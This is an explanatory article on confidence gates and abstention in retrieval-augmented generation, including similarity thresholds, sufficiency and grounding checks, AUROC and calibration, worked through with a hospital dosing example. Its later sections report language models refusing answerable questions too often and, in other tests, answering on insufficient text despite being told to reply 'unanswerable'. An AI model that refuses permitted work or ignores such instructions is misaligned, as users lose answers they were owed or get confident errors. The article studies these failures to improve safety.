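# Retrieval confidence thresholds as a safety mechanism, and how they fail

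## How does a retrieval system decide whether to answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model, which answers a question from those passages, usually with references. The method suits hospitals, law firms, banks and public services because a model's training data mostly lacks their guidelines, contracts and rules, or contains old versions of them.

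The search step returns the closest passages it can find, however poor the match, and a language model that receives poor passages will often answer anyway. Many developers therefore add a gate, a rule that releases or withholds an answer based on one or more scores. The threshold is the value a score must reach. When the gate withholds an answer, the system abstains by either declining to answer or handing the question to a person. A gate protects users only if its score tends to be high for correct answers and low for wrong ones.

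### One question, step by step

Suppose a hospital pharmacist uses an assistant that searches the hospital's medicines guidance, and asks it what dose of a certain antibiotic to give a patient in kidney failure. Failing kidneys clear many drugs slowly, so ordinary doses can build up to a toxic level. The guidance's page on standard adult dosing gives 500 mg every eight hours. The right dose for this patient is 500 mg once a day, but that figure is in a separate table for kidney patients, which nobody loaded into the system.

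Before it receives a question, the system splits every document into passages called chunks. *Retrieval*, OpenAI's guide to its document search, lists a default chunk size of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), with 400 tokens shared between neighbouring chunks. The overlap makes it less likely that a split will separate a table about a drug from the heading that names the drug.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The two current models in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* produce lists of 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default. When the pharmacist asks the question, the same model embeds it too, and the system compares the question's list $q$ with each passage's list $p$. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between them:

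$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

For the two-number lists $q=(3,4)$ and $p=(4,3)$, the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24 and each list has length 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Doubling $p$ to $(8,6)$ leaves the cosine at 0.96, because it depends only on direction. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

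The system ranks the passages by this similarity score. Developers apply most thresholds to the top score, which is the score of the first passage. OpenAI's guide illustrates the ranking with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 0.65, although it shares no word with the question. A sentence naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon scores 0.43, and one about a delicious moon cake scores 0.28. The order is right, but the Armstrong sentence contains no date even though it is on the subject.

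Some systems add a second ranking step using a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together and scores the pair. *Node Postprocessor Modules*, from the documentation of the popular RAG toolkit LlamaIndex, lists options ranging from small models of this kind to full language models that judge relevance. Reranker scores have their own scale. Cohere, which sells a reranker, warns that its scores depend on the query and are meant for ranking, so a passage that scores twice as high as another is not necessarily twice as relevant.

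Last, the system puts the best passages and the question into a prompt, and the language model writes the answer and attaches a citation. In the pharmacy, the standard adult page ranks first with a similarity of, say, 0.86. It names the right drug and covers dosing. The assistant replies that the dose is 500 mg every eight hours and cites the page. The patient is about to get three times the right daily dose, even though no component has malfunctioned.

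### Where a gate can sit

Deciding whether to answer takes the least computation when the system does it directly after the search, using the similarity score. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) describes this as how many production systems decide when to abstain, and points to the design of two common toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex. The documentation of both toolkits supports this, with some qualifications.

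Developers have to set a similarity cutoff themselves. By default, LangChain's *as_retriever* returns the four most similar passages, with no minimum score. A developer who selects the "similarity_score_threshold" option sets a minimum, which is 0.8 in the documentation's example. LlamaIndex's *Node Postprocessor* describes a filter that runs after retrieval and before the model writes its answer. Its example cutoff of 0.75 removes a passage that scores 0.7 and keeps one that scores 0.8. The example in LlamaIndex's list of modules uses a cutoff of 0.7. Cloudflare's *Retrieval configuration* offers a "match threshold" between 0 and 1. OpenAI offers a similar setting and cautions that a higher value may exclude useful passages. In an older version of its file search tool, the default was 0, which filters nothing.

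The numbers in these examples are illustrations, and the pages don't explain how they were derived. For OpenAI's three moon sentences, the choice of cutoff determines whether the system keeps the answer. A cutoff of 0.7, 0.75 or 0.8 on their cosines would discard all three sentences, including the one with the answer. A cutoff of 0.4 would keep both the answer and the Armstrong sentence.

The same question and passage, with the same embeddings, can also get different scores depending on how the database measures distance. LangChain's source code has separate formulas for converting distances into scores. If the database measures cosine distance, the score is the cosine. If it measures straight-line distance $d$, the score is $1-d/\sqrt{2}$. For embeddings of length 1, $d=\sqrt{2-2\cos(q,p)}$, so the sentence about July 1969, with its cosine of 0.65, would have a distance of 0.84 and a score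 of 0.41. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore keep that sentence with the first kind of database and drop it with the second.

A cutoff of this sort also doesn't, by itself, stop the system from answering. If no passage reaches the threshold, LangChain's code logs a warning and returns an empty list. Unless the developer adds a rule for the empty list, the language model may still answer from its training alone, which is probably the opposite of what the person who set the threshold intended.

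The cutoffs above don't stop the pharmacy error, because 0.86 clears them all. A gate that checks whether the retrieved text is sufficient has a better chance. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient if and only if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in that text. In one of its examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. A language model can give a yes-or-no rating from the question and the passages, without an answer key. The standard adult page should fail this check, because it contains no dose for patients with failing kidneys.

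A simpler version leaves this judgement to the model that writes the answer. Google Cloud's *Data store tool settings* includes a sample prompt with an instruction to output "NOT_ENOUGH_INFORMATION" if the sources do not contain the answer. If the model outputs this, the software treats the question as one it could not match. This approach needs no separate model, but it depends on how reliably the answering model follows the instruction.

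The model's own confidence is another signal. For open models, Joren and colleagues measured it by sampling 20 answers to each question and asking the model five times whether its answer was correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, they used one prompt that asked for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. They then fed this confidence and the sufficiency label into a small statistical model that predicts whether the answer is wrong, and set the threshold on its output. Self-rated confidence alone could easily miss the pharmacy error, because 500 mg every eight hours is the usual dose of the drug and the page in the prompt supports it.

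Other gates check the answer after it is generated. They measure faithfulness, the degree to which the retrieved text supports the answer's claims. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one, described in *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. It computes a grounding score and a relevance score, each with its own threshold between 0 and 0.99. If a developer sets both thresholds at 0.7, the service blocks every answer that scores below 0.7 on either. In AWS's example, the source lists London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and a user asks for the capital of Japan. The answer "The capital of Japan is London" fails on grounding, while "The capital of UK is London" is true and grounded but fails on relevance.

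Google Cloud's version assigns one of five confidence levels to whether the documents support everything in the answer, and the developer chooses the minimum level to accept. A related setting, in Google Cloud's *google.cloud.ces v1.types.DataStoreTool.GroundingConfig*, replaces an answer below the threshold with only the relevant snippets. In the pharmacy, that fallback would show the pharmacist the standard adult page without the sentence that misapplies it, but also without a warning.

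A citation check is narrower than a faithfulness check because it tests only whether the cited source supports each individual claim. A low score at any of these points does not have to make the system refuse to answer. The overview *Confidence-Gated RAG Systems* lists methods in which low confidence triggers a first or second search before the system refuses.

### Five properties behind one number

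If the assistant shows the pharmacist a single figure labelled "confidence", it could refer to any of five properties: whether the passage is on topic, whether it contains enough information to answer the question, whether the answer follows from it, whether the source's contents are true and still in force, and whether the answer is correct, which is the only one that matters to the patient.

The table compares the pharmacy case with two variations. In the first, the search finds a page on kidney failure that the hospital has since withdrawn because its dose was too high. In the second, the search finds only the standard adult page, but the model gives the correct kidney dose, which it learned in training.

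| Property | Adult page, answer repeats it | Withdrawn kidney page, answer repeats it | Adult page, model recalls the kidney dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage is on topic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passage is sufficient | No | Yes | No |
| Answer follows from the passage | In part | Yes | No |
| Source is right | Yes, for healthy kidneys | No | Yes, for healthy kidneys |
| Answer is correct | No | No | Yes |

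The withdrawn page passes the first three tests but yields a dangerous answer. Joren and colleagues deliberately count a text as sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong, because a system in use has no answer key to check it against. The only correct answer in the table has no support in the retrieved text, so a strict gate on sufficiency or faithfulness would withhold it.

A faithfulness check that compares only the sentence "The dose is 500 mg every eight hours" with the adult page will find it there almost word for word. A check that also includes the question, and so tests the claim that this is the dose in kidney failure, should find no support. Two products that both advertise a faithfulness score can therefore give opposite results for this answer.

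### Measuring a gate

Suppose the hospital tests the assistant on 100 questions with the gate off, and its pharmacists mark 75 answers correct and 25 wrong. With the gate on, the assistant answers 60 of the questions, 54 of them correctly.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Withheld | 21 | 19 | 40 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Coverage, the share of questions the system answers, is 60%. Selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct, is 54 out of 60, or 90%. The gate prevented 19 errors, but it also withheld 21 correct answers, more than half of everything it stopped. It let through 6 confident errors, which are wrong answers that the system's signals mark as safe, and the antibiotic dose could well be one of them. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention.

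Selective accuracy means little without coverage, since a developer can often raise it by setting the threshold so high that the assistant answers only a few easy questions. With the hospital's gate, the assistant got 6 of 60 answers wrong, compared with about 15 if the gate had picked 60 questions at random. Holdcroft and colleagues make a similar comparison at fixed levels of coverage. They rank questions by confidence, answer only the top 10%, 25% or 50%, and compare the accuracy with that of a system that never abstains.

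Coverage and selective accuracy describe performance at one threshold, while AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the underlying score across all thresholds. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The hospital's 75 successes and 25 failures form 75 × 25 = 1,875 pairs. Suppose the only available score is the gate's verdict, answered or withheld. In 54 × 19 = 1,026 pairs, the gate correctly answered the success and withheld the failure. In 21 × 6 = 126 pairs, it did the reverse. The other 723 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is (1,026 + 361.5) / 1,875, or 0.74.

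Any AUROC also depends on what counts as a success. In most of their tests, Holdcroft and colleagues count a search as successful if it returns at least one relevant passage, which is a less demanding standard than a correct answer.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers. If the assistant gives each of its 60 answers a confidence of 90% and 54 are correct, it is well calibrated on them. If it gives each a confidence of 99%, the pharmacists will expect about one error at most but get six. Scores can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving a set of well-calibrated scores leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes the stated confidence too low.

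Similarity scores are easy to mistake for probabilities because they tend to fall between 0 and 1. OpenAI's guide prints the moon cosines as percentages. But the adult dosing page's score of 0.86 is the cosine of an angle between two lists of numbers, not an 86% chance that the dose is right. Only a test on questions with known answers can show how often a top score of 0.86 goes with the right text.

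## Does a high similarity score mean the right text was found?

A similarity score ranks passages well for a single question, but it is much less reliable for judging whether the top passage is the right one, especially when the answer depends on a date, a condition or an exception.

### What training rewards

Developers train a retriever, the model that does the searching, on questions paired with one passage that answers them and several that don't. Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. If $s^+$ is the score of the right passage, $s_j^-$ are the scores of the wrong ones and $t$ is a fixed constant, the usual loss is

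$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s^+/t}}{e^{s^+/t}+\sum_j e^{s_j^-/t}}$$

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, and it falls as the right passage's score rises relative to those of the wrong ones. Adding 0.1 to every score for a question multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the loss doesn't change. Training therefore does little to make a score of 0.86 mean the same thing for two different questions.

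The wrong passages used in training also tend to be easy to rule out. Many developers take them from the other questions in the same training batch, and most of those concern other subjects, so a model can often rank the right passage first by matching the subject alone. Holdcroft and colleagues point out that this kind of training rewards closeness in meaning without explicitly encoding logical or time constraints. A passage can share a question's subject and vocabulary, miss the one condition that decides the answer, and still score high, as the adult dosing page did in the pharmacy. A bank customer who asks what the overdraft fee was before April will probably get the page with the current fee, because it matches everything in the question except the date.

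### Using the whole list of scores

Long before language models wrote answers, researchers were trying to predict, without anyone checking the results, whether a search had worked. This problem is called query performance prediction. Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft published a paper on it in 2002, and one use was to let a search engine treat hard queries differently from easy ones. Many of the methods measure how scores vary down the list of results, on the assumption that a relevant passage scores well above the rest, while a failed search returns many passages with similar scores.

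Holdcroft and colleagues compared the top score with five measures of this kind, all of which need only the scores the search has already produced. The table gives the formulas for $k$ scores $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_k$ with mean $\mu$, and their values for two invented questions to the hospital assistant, using five passages each. For the kidney dose, the scores are 0.86, 0.85, 0.84, 0.83 and 0.82, because the guidance has many pages on antibiotic dosing but none has the right dose. For the storage temperature of a particular vaccine, one page has the answer and the scores are 0.86, 0.70, 0.66, 0.64 and 0.64.

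| Measure | Formula | Kidney dose | Vaccine storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | $s_1$ | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Score gap | $s_1-s_k$ | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Standard deviation | $\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (s_i-\mu)^2}$ | 0.014 | 0.083 |
| Normalized query commitment (NQC) | $\sigma \big/ \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \lvert s_i\rvert$ | 0.017 | 0.118 |
| Maximum iterative standard deviation | largest $\sigma$ of the first $i$ scores, for $i$ from 2 to $k$ | 0.014 | 0.086 |
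| Linearized score magnitude and variance (LSMV) | $s_1\times\sigma$ | 0.012 | 0.071 |

No threshold on the top score can separate these two questions. With a threshold of 0.1 on the gap, the system would answer the vaccine question and withhold the kidney dose, as the hospital wants. But if the hospital had loaded five near-identical copies of the vaccine page, all five would score about 0.86, the gap would almost vanish, and the gate would withhold a good answer.

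### The Magnitude Mirage study

Holdcroft and colleagues tested these measures with 11 retrievers on 28 datasets. The retrievers were BM25 (an older method that matches keywords), seven general embedding models and three models trained for questions that require reasoning. Four datasets came from BEIR, a standard collection of search tests, and covered subjects such as scientific claims and finance. Twelve came from TEMPO, where the right document depends on time, and twelve from BRIGHT, where finding the right document takes reasoning, as when a maths problem calls for a theorem it doesn't name. A search counted as a success if at least one relevant passage appeared in the first 25 results. The score gap was the top score minus the 25th.

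The table shows how well the top score and the gap separated successful searches from failed ones. The averages are unweighted means of the published figures for the 11 retrievers.

| Type of search | Top score: average AUROC (range) | Score gap: average AUROC (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary semantic search (BEIR) | 0.69 (0.583–0.754) | 0.75 (0.626–0.805) |
| Time-dependent questions (TEMPO) | 0.58 (0.472–0.649) | 0.66 (0.526–0.709) |
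| Logical questions (BRIGHT) | 0.55 (0.520–0.611) | 0.62 (0.605–0.653) |

On ordinary searches, the top similarity score was a fair signal of whether the best retrievers had found the right text, rating about 0.75 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5. On logical questions, it was close to useless for all of them. The researchers call the false reassurance of a high score the Magnitude Mirage.

The gap did better than the top score in nearly every case, and on 23 of the 28 datasets when averaged over the retrievers. The largest improvement was for Instructor-Large on ordinary searches, where the top score reached 0.583, the gap 0.724 and LSMV 0.741. The researchers estimated that the benefit of replacing the top score was five to ten times the difference between the alternatives, so the choice of spread measure seems to matter little. But the gap was slightly worse than the top score for BM25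 on ordinary searches, and barely better for ReasonIR, one of the reasoning models.

The gap is a better signal on logical questions, but still not a good one. Its average there, 0.62, is lower than the top score's average on ordinary searches.

Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, found much the same for the top score with 14 retrievers on BRIGHT, where AUROC ran from 0.51 to 0.61 depending on the retriever and the cutoff. This is not an independent replication, because all three people who wrote the Magnitude Mirage study also worked on this one. The best retriever, Diver, scored 29.4 out of 100 for ranking quality and BM25 scored 14.5, yet BM25's top score predicted success slightly better (AUROC of 0.602 against 0.584, counting the first ten passages). An organisation that upgrades its search may therefore get better passages without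 getting a more reliable confidence threshold.

### From passages to answers

Users care about the answer, so Holdcroft and colleagues also tested a full system on 1,384 BRIGHT questions. They gave the top five passages for each question to Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, and instructed it to give the best possible answer and not to refuse. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, marked each answer correct or incorrect against BRIGHT's reference documents. The researchers then used each score as a gate at three levels of coverage.

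| Gate | Accuracy at 10% coverage | At 25% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 65.8% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Score gap | 74.1% | 71.0% | 68.8% |

Accuracy was 63.5% with no gate. Gating on the top score raised it by only 2.3 percentage points, even though the gate withheld answers to nine in ten questions. Gating on the gap instead raised it by 10.6 points.

With one retriever, Qwen2, the top-score gate lowered accuracy. The system answered 65.8% of questions correctly with no gate, but only 39.1% (about 54 of 138) of the tenth with the highest top scores. It answered 76.8% of the tenth with the largest gaps correctly. The AUROC of Qwen2's top score for correct answers was 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.46), so higher similarity went with worse answers. This may be partly because the ranking appears to mix BRIGHT's 12 subjects. If Qwen2 gives high scores to everything in a subject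 that the answering model handles badly, most of the questions that pass a top-score gate will come from that subject. The same could happen at a hospital that sets one threshold for all its departments.

With RaDeR, another reasoning model, the top score did better than the gap, with 72.5% accuracy at 10% coverage compared with 66.7%. The top score was also ahead with BM25, but by less than a point. Each of these accuracy figures is based on about 138 questions, so chance alone could move any of them by around seven points in either direction.

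The averages also have an unexplained mismatch. The main text describes them as covering 11 retrievers, but the detailed results list 14, and the stated total of 19,376 question–retriever pairs is 14 × 1,384. The three extra retrievers are Qwen2, Nomic and Instructor-XL, and Qwen2's 39.1% pulls the top-score average down. Across only the 11 retrievers in the main tests, accuracy is 63.3% with no gate. At 10% coverage, it is 68.1% with the top score and 73.3% with the gap. This reduces the gap's lead from 8.3 points to 5.2 and makes the top score look somewhat more useful.

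The gap was also a weak predictor of correct answers. Its AUROC averaged 0.573 over the 14 retrievers, against 0.513 for the top score. One likely reason is that many answers depended little on the search. Diver ranked texts on BRIGHT far better than Contriever, an older embedding model that scored 11.1 out of 100, but answer accuracy was only 5.3 points higher with Diver (65.2% against 59.9%). The answering model was probably relying on its training for many questions, and no measure of the search results can predict how well it does that.

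The retrieval tests counted a search as successful even if the relevant passage ranked 25th, although the answering model read only five passages. This lenient definition doesn't seem to explain the main result. When the researchers counted only the first five passages, the top score's AUROC on logical questions was 0.54 to 0.60 and the gap's was 0.58 to 0.66. It is less clear whether the answer results would hold elsewhere, because they come from one answering model and one judge. The answering model was also told never to refuse. A model that could decline might catch some of the same errors by itself, so the gap would add less.

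### Other questions, other gaps

A single relevant passage is often not enough, because multi-hop questions need facts from two or more passages, such as one that names a film's director and another that gives the director's birthplace. In *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, Bacellar (2026) counted a search as successful only if the first five passages included every one needed. He tested several signals in five combinations of dataset and search method, and scored each signal by the area under a curve of success rate against coverage, where a larger area is better.

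In all five tests, the top score beat the gap between the first and second passages. With plain embedding search on a dataset called MuSiQue, for example, the top score reached 0.510, the gap 0.412 and random ordering 0.366. These results may differ from those of Holdcroft and colleagues because they measured the gap between the first and 25th passages. If a question needs two passages, a successful search should give both high scores, which makes the gap between the first and second small. Bacellar also tried dividing the top score by the average of the first 50, which is closer to the wider gap, and this beat the plain top score in three of the five tests. Developers who read that "the score gap" works better therefore need to check which passages were compared.

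The best signal also varied between datasets. On one of them, question length alone tied for first place. Bacellar's method combines up to nine features, including question length and several score statistics, in a small statistical model fitted to searches with known outcomes. It was best or roughly level with the best in all five tests. On MuSiQue, with a stronger search method that uses a language model to choose passages, 39.5% of all searches failed, compared with 20.6% of the half that Bacellar's method rated safest.

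Spread measures can predict answer quality less well than the top score on simple questions too. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave a small Llama model the top two passages for each question in Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia. They measured how closely each signal tracked answer quality, using a rank correlation that is 0 for no relation and 1 for perfect agreement. The top score had a correlation of 0.16 when BM25 retrieved the passages and 0.23 when the embedding model E5 did. NQC, one of the spread measures in the table above, had correlations of 0.06 and 0.12.

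The evidence for preferring the gap is fairly good for embedding models on hard questions and much weaker elsewhere. None of the correlations in Tian and colleagues' test was strong. This is consistent with an older evaluation by Chifu and others (2025), cited by Holdcroft and colleagues, which found that the predictive power of these methods varies a great deal between collections and search methods.

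### Reranker scores

A reranker's score isn't a reliable gate, even though a reranker reads the question and passage together and could in principle detect a wrong date or missing condition that an embedding blurs. In Tian and colleagues' test, the top score from the reranker MonoT5 had a correlation of 0.22 with answer quality, about the same as E5's top score without reranking. NQC computed on the reranker's scores had a correlation of −0.13, so a developer who added the reranker and kept a spread-based gate would have selected slightly worse answers.

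Fitting the gate to the particular model helps. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Faysse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Reranking*, tested 22 embedding models and rerankers on six datasets in English, French and Chinese, with ten candidate passages for each question. They compared three simple signals (the top score, the standard deviation and the gap between first and second) with a linear regression that predicts the quality of the ranking from all ten scores in order:

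$$u=\beta_0+\beta_1 s_1+\dots+\beta_{10}s_{10}$$

The regression did better than the simple signals and takes almost no computation. But it needs a set of questions for which someone has marked the relevant passages, and most organisations that copy a threshold from a documentation page don't have such a set.

Reranking may also change how the answering model behaves. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of whether systems decline when they should, compared an ordinary search with one that also rewrote the question and reranked the results. Across 12 models, average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.4%, but the rate of correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 49.8%. The second search added two steps at once, so the drop may not be due to reranking. A plausible explanation is that better-matched passages make an unanswerable question look answerable.

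### Off-topic questions and near misses

Top scores do help to reject questions that have nothing to do with the documents. Mohammadian and Nemati, in *Structural Limits of Guardrail Optimization in Resource-Constrained RAG*, built an assistant on the seven Harry Potter novels, with a similarity threshold in front of a very small language model. They asked it 100 questions about the books, 50 general-knowledge questions and 25 near misses, which concerned Harry Potter but had answers outside the books, such as questions about the films' actors. At the setting they chose, the outcomes were:

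| Type of question | Threshold refused | Model refused | System answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the books | 18% | 1% | 81% |
| Near miss | 24% | 12% | 64% |
| Off topic | 86% | 0% | 14% |

The threshold blocked most off-topic questions, but it let near misses through almost as often as questions the books could answer. When the only score is whether a question passed the threshold, as with the hospital's gate earlier, the AUROC is 0.84 for distinguishing answerable questions from off-topic ones and 0.53 for distinguishing answerable questions from near misses.

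Moving the threshold only traded one kind of error for another. Loosening it raised the share of book questions that got through from 38% to 82%, but lowered the share of the other 75 questions that it blocked from 94.7% to 65.3%. Passing the threshold was also a poor sign that the answer would be correct. At the chosen setting, human graders marked only 17 of the 100 book questions as correctly answered, or about one in five of those that the system answered. With a model about three times the size, graders marked only 6 as correct, and the system declined 16% of the book questions, against 1% with the smaller model.

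In this small study, the first setting, tested before any tuning, let through 96% of the book questions and blocked every off-topic question and 84% of the near misses. It did better on all three counts than the setting the researchers later chose. They recorded no change to the search between that run and the next. They suspect that someone rebuilt the database, but could not confirm it. If the first run was sound, similarity can separate near misses from book questions better than the later figures suggest. The study had only 25 near misses, so each one moves the near-miss percentage by four points.

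In both runs the threshold stopped most off-topic questions, so a hospital could reasonably use it to reject questions about football or tax. The questions that endanger patients are mostly near misses like the one about the kidney dose, and for those the gate has to check whether the retrieved passage contains the answer.

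## Can a system tell whether the retrieved text is enough to answer?

Language models usually notice when a passage is plainly off topic, but they do much worse with near misses like the adult dosing page. Models also often answer correctly from incomplete text, so a gate that blocks all such answers based on this judgement would block many correct ones.

### Relevance, sufficiency and entailment

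Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, use a trivia question to distinguish relevant text from text that is sufficient to answer: the "Page Not Found" code takes its name from room 404, which held a database of error messages in what famous laboratory? A passage explaining what a 404 error means and what causes it is highly relevant but insufficient because it doesn't name the laboratory, while a passage that places room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient.

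The CERN story is an internet legend, but this doesn't affect the label, because under the definition Joren and colleagues use, an answer only has to be plausible, not true. "Plausible" means the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about a birthplace.

Entailment is narrower than sufficiency, because an entailment test checks whether the text supports one particular answer. Text that entails an answer is always sufficient, but sufficient text may not entail the answer in the answer key, for instance when the key is about one person and the text is about another with the same name. A sufficiency check doesn't need an answer, so a gate can run it before the model writes anything.

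Whether a text is enough to answer a question often depends on a single connecting fact. In an example from Joren and colleagues, a text says that Bob's mother was born in New York, which doesn't establish where Bob was born. The text would be enough if it also said that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

### A language model as the judge

To test whether software can apply the definition, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand. They deliberately made the set hard, often by including insufficient texts that named the person or place in the question. They then compared five automatic methods with the human labels.

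| Method | Needs the correct answer | Accuracy | Share of sufficient texts it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example | No | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | No | 87.0% | 87.1% |
| FLAMe, a smaller grading model | No | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 72.6% |
| Search for the correct answer in the text | Yes | 80.9% | 75.8% |

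The best judge made eight mistakes in 115 cases, a small enough sample that its true accuracy on similar questions could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. The questions came from general-knowledge datasets, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate the judge would be on dosing tables or contracts.

One proposed improvement is to have the judge identify what is missing. In the method of *Knowing What's Missing* (2026), a model generates several guesses about the missing information, chooses the one they agree on, and rereads the text to confirm that it is absent. For the pharmacist's question, the model should identify the dose in kidney failure as missing, then confirm that the text doesn't give it. In the paper's tests, the method's judgements were more accurate than those of the alternatives.

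An organisation testing its system has the correct answers, so it can apply a stricter standard. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), an audit of questions on Mexican financial regulation, checks whether the retrieved text supports every fact that the correct answer depends on, and records the support as full, partial or absent. The hospital's withdrawn kidney page is sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, but it would fail this audit because it doesn't support the correct dose.

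### What the 2024 models did

Joren and colleagues used their judge to sort questions from three datasets: FreshQA, which has time-sensitive questions, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions mostly require combining several facts. They then looked at how four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemma 27B) answered each group.

Even when the retrieved text was sufficient, the models gave some wrong answers, usually more often than they declined to answer. Better search alone therefore can't remove the errors. When the text was insufficient, the models declined more often but also gave more wrong answers.

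The models also answered correctly in 35–62% of the cases where the retrieved text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think the main reason is that the models already knew many of the answers from training. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess could be right. In other cases the text supplied one of the facts needed and the model knew the rest, and in a few the judge had wrongly labelled the text as insufficient.

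Suppose the retrieved text is insufficient for 40 of the hospital's 100 test questions. If the model answers those 40 correctly as often as in this study, a system that withholds every answer based on insufficient text would withhold between 14 and 25 correct answers. It would probably withhold fewer correct answers if the questions were about the hospital's own rules, which a model is unlikely to have learned in training.

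The models also declined to answer less often when given text. Abstention fell from 84.1% of questions to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this fall is intended, since the text often contained the answer. More worryingly, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no text and to 66.1% with insufficient text. They suggest that any added text makes a model more confident.

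### Newer models

Tests of newer models don't show the same simple pattern. *DeclineCraft* tests 27 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, on questions from a wiki about the video game Minecraft. The models could search the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, which contained the answers to 700 questions. The answers to the other 300 were only in pages that players wrote later. On those 300, the models correctly abstained an average of 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% after one search.

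The two studies measured different things, so this result and the seemingly opposite one from 2024 aren't directly comparable. Joren and colleagues counted abstentions on questions that all had answers. *DeclineCraft* counts them only where the model should abstain, and gives no credit for denying that something exists. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives. The game added this item after the cut-off, and the answer is 4 points. Qwen3 32B replied that the item was not recognised and would therefore give 0. A hospital assistant that made the same mistake about a new drug would give a definite answer with no evidence for it.

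In *DeclineCraft*, more searching made the models worse at declining unanswerable questions. When they could ask for up to two further rounds of retrieval, correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). In one case, a model first declined a question about an unfamiliar creature, the Sulfur Cube, then answered it from a passage about Magma Cubes. This matters for products such as the one in Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, which searches repeatedly for sufficient context before it answers. However, *DeclineCraft* didn't test that product, and its follow-up procedure was fairly simple.

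Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. An organisation that moves to a newer model can't assume it will be better at recognising when the retrieved text is insufficient.

Models seem to recognise insufficient text more reliably when it is irrelevant than when it comes close to the answer. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) gave three models five irrelevant documents per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B recognised the problem more than 99% of the time, and GPT-5 nano 94% of the time. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, used harder cases, many of them built from passages that name the right people and places but lack a needed fact. They told 12 open models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents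 lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the insufficient cases.

Judging whether the retrieved text is enough is harder with several documents than with one. For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that leading models could answer and used language models to introduce a flaw, such as a missing fact or a contradiction. The best refusal accuracy was 73.0% with a single document (Claude Sonnet 4) and 47.4% with several (DeepSeek-R1). A refusal counted only if the model also gave the right reason, so models refused more often than these figures suggest. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning helped.

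A model can also score well on refusals by refusing too often. In the single-document test, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction between sources but was especially prone to abstain when the text was sufficient. In *MuninAI* (2026), giving two recent Qwen models five retrieved abstracts lowered their accuracy by 21 and 18 percentage points compared with giving them no text. When the search missed the right document, the models treated the information as unavailable and didn't try to answer from their training. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared three commercial products whose attempted answers were almost equally accurate and found that the share of questions they declined ranged from 0.2% to 11.1%.

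Training a model to abstain seems to change where it falls on this tradeoff without removing the tradeoff. In *DeclineCraft*, this training raised Qwen2.5 3B's correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

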